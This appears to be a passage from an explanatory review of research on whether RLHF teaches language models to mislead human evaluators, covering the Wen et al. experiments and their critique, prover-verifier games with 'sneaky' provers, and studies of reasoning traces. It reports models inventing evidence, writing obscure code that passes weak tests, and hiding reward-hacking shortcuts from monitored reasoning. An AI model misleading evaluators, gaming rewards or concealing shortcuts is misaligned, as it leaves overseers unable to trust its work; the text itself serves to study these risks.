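The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other predicted votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. Students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

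The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model gave each answer before or after training. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
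| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, readers chose the wrong one of two options 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

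Approval understates the damage in that case, because it rose by 6.0 points while readers' error rate rose by 15.6. If accuracy stayed the same, readers must have accepted about 10.8 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 4.8 more right ones (10.8 − 4.8 = 6.0 and 10.8 + 4.8 = 15.6). So training seems to have made right answers less convincing as well. In programming, the two rises were almost equal, so nearly all the students' extra mistakes were accepting wrong programs.

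The evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

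The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented better evidence. It convinced one reader with made-up statistics in an answer about academic publishing. The programming model became convincing by writing code that was harder to follow. Students could no longer find the mistake by reading, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first one.

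These evaluators were not the kind of experts who usually rate medical or legal reasoning, and three minutes was far too little time to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Experts with more time should catch more mistakes, although errors planted in AI advice also misled physicians trained to check it. The models were small and are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

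### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the experiment's code. They found that on the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check the argument and could reward only how plausible it sounded. The code also cut the passages so short that the model answering the questions rarely received enough of the story to work out the answer.

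These problems made it hard for the model to raise its score honestly. If it could not see the relevant part of the story, it could do little to improve except argue more persuasively. The critics therefore think much of the misleading behavior may come from an unrealistic setup rather than from RLHF as developers normally use it. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

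One corrected experiment can't rule out a smaller effect, and Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. But the large increases on the reading task are now weak evidence about RLHF in general. The programming result also needs caution because, as Wen and colleagues disclosed, the reward came from two easy tests, and the model learned to pass easy tests, as would be expected. They had some justification for using those tests, since passing them correlated at 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as well as two students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

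The reading experiment may still be a fair model of some expert ratings. A physician who reads a rationale without the patient's record, or a lawyer who has no time to look up the cases, is in much the same position as a reward model without the story. Training on such ratings would reward arguments that sound right to someone who can't check them. The obvious remedy is to give raters the record and time to read it, but this makes each rating much more expensive.

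### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Training a model only to be correct creates a different problem, because its solutions can become hard for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for right answers to grade-school math problems, regardless of how it wrote its solutions. It became very accurate, but started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, where the research took place, human contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

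The team then tried to train for correctness and readability together. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. In each round, the verifier was first trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples with known answers. The prover was then trained in two roles, a helpful one in which it had to convince the verifier with correct solutions and a sneaky one in which it had to do so with incorrect solutions. The next round's verifier was trained on these new solutions too, so it could learn from mistakes the previous verifier had missed.

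In the version that worked best, the helpful prover's reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was above or below the average score for solutions to the same problem.

| Helpful prover's solution | More convincing than average | Less convincing than average |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +V | −1 |
| Wrong | −V | −1 |

A more convincing wrong solution therefore brings the helpful prover a larger penalty. Training on approval alone would give a convincing solution a reward of +V whether it was right or wrong. The sneaky prover's reward reverses the two signs in the first column.

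Over successive rounds, the helpful prover got more answers right, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the prover was substantially more accurate than the original model, and people could still check its solutions about as well. This is good evidence that readability can help people recognize correct work. The result is surprising because no person took part in the training, and only a small language model had to accept the prover's solutions.

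Over the same rounds, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, and their mistakes could be as small as one misread phrase in the problem. The team warns that this human test was a pilot with design flaws. Still, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so a model that has learned to write checkable solutions may also be able to write subtly wrong ones.

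Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. With enough training, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally made it harder to fool. Contractors did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, but that test had the same flaws as the earlier one.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to read but less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. ProofRank found a similar loss when its researchers told models to write shorter proofs. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. It might do better if it could work out the answer in any form first and then write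 the explanation.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training a solver only for correctness, then training a separate "translator" model to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The translation may not describe how the solver reached its answer, but a reader can still check it.

The method also needs known answers, because the reward depends on whether a solution is right. Grade-school math has them, and a medical version could use cases with confirmed diagnoses. An unsettled question of contract law has no known answer, so developers could not determine whether a convincing argument should earn +V or −V. They would have to rely on lawyers' approval, or train on questions with clear answers and hope that the habit of writing checkable arguments carries over. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether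 it does.

### Traces that readers disliked and models learned from

Developers often train a small model to imitate the reasoning traces of a larger one. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found that choosing the traces that are clearest to readers can be a poor way to get the best model.

Researchers used questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time. They trained four small models on each of four kinds of text: reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations of those traces, and short traces that a program built from the relevant facts. All the examples ended in the right answer. Separately, 100 people from the crowd-work site Prolific each rated five examples of one kind of text from 1 to 5.

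| Average rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Helped the reader see why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings could not be 3.46, so they are probably averages.)

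Readers rated the R1 traces worst on every quality, yet training on them produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, all but Qwen3-8B. The program-built traces, which readers generally liked best, were among the least useful for training.

The raters were crowd workers, so the result doesn't show that experts would dislike the traces that help models most. It also doesn't show that the R1 traces contained better reasoning, because a text can be useful for training without being correct. The long R1 traces may have given the small models more to learn from. It was reasonable for readers to prefer the program-built traces, which were easy to follow and correct by construction. A developer could train on the long traces and show readers the summaries, which is close to what Bhambri and colleagues recommend.

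*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper by the same three researchers, tested whether the traces had to be correct. A program built two-step traces that identified the type of question and picked out the relevant facts. The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on traces with the wrong type and the wrong facts. Both groups were trained with the right final answers.

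One question asked where else a man worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A model trained on incorrect reasoning traces cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia. Graded only against an answer key, this response would get full marks despite the flawed reasoning, as GPT-4V's did when it reached correct diagnoses with flawed explanations.

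Models often gave right answers with wrong traces, doing so on 25.7%, 32.7% and 71.54% of the problems in three datasets. The highest figure apparently comes from a model trained on correct traces, because the models trained on wrong traces never picked out the right facts on that dataset. Training on correct traces was therefore not enough to make the model's own traces correct.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On the questions about overlapping events, the small Qwen model got 63.9% right after training on wrong traces, 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% after training without traces. A larger Llama model did slightly better with correct traces than with wrong ones (82.0% against 79.3%), but no better than without traces. All the traces followed a rigid two-step pattern, and the models may have learned to copy the pattern while finding the answer some other way. Results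 for longer reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones, could be quite different.

Developers could also score the reasoning traces directly and train the model to write ones that look better. Kirchner and colleagues warned that this might teach a model to hide its intentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task properly) 61% less, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
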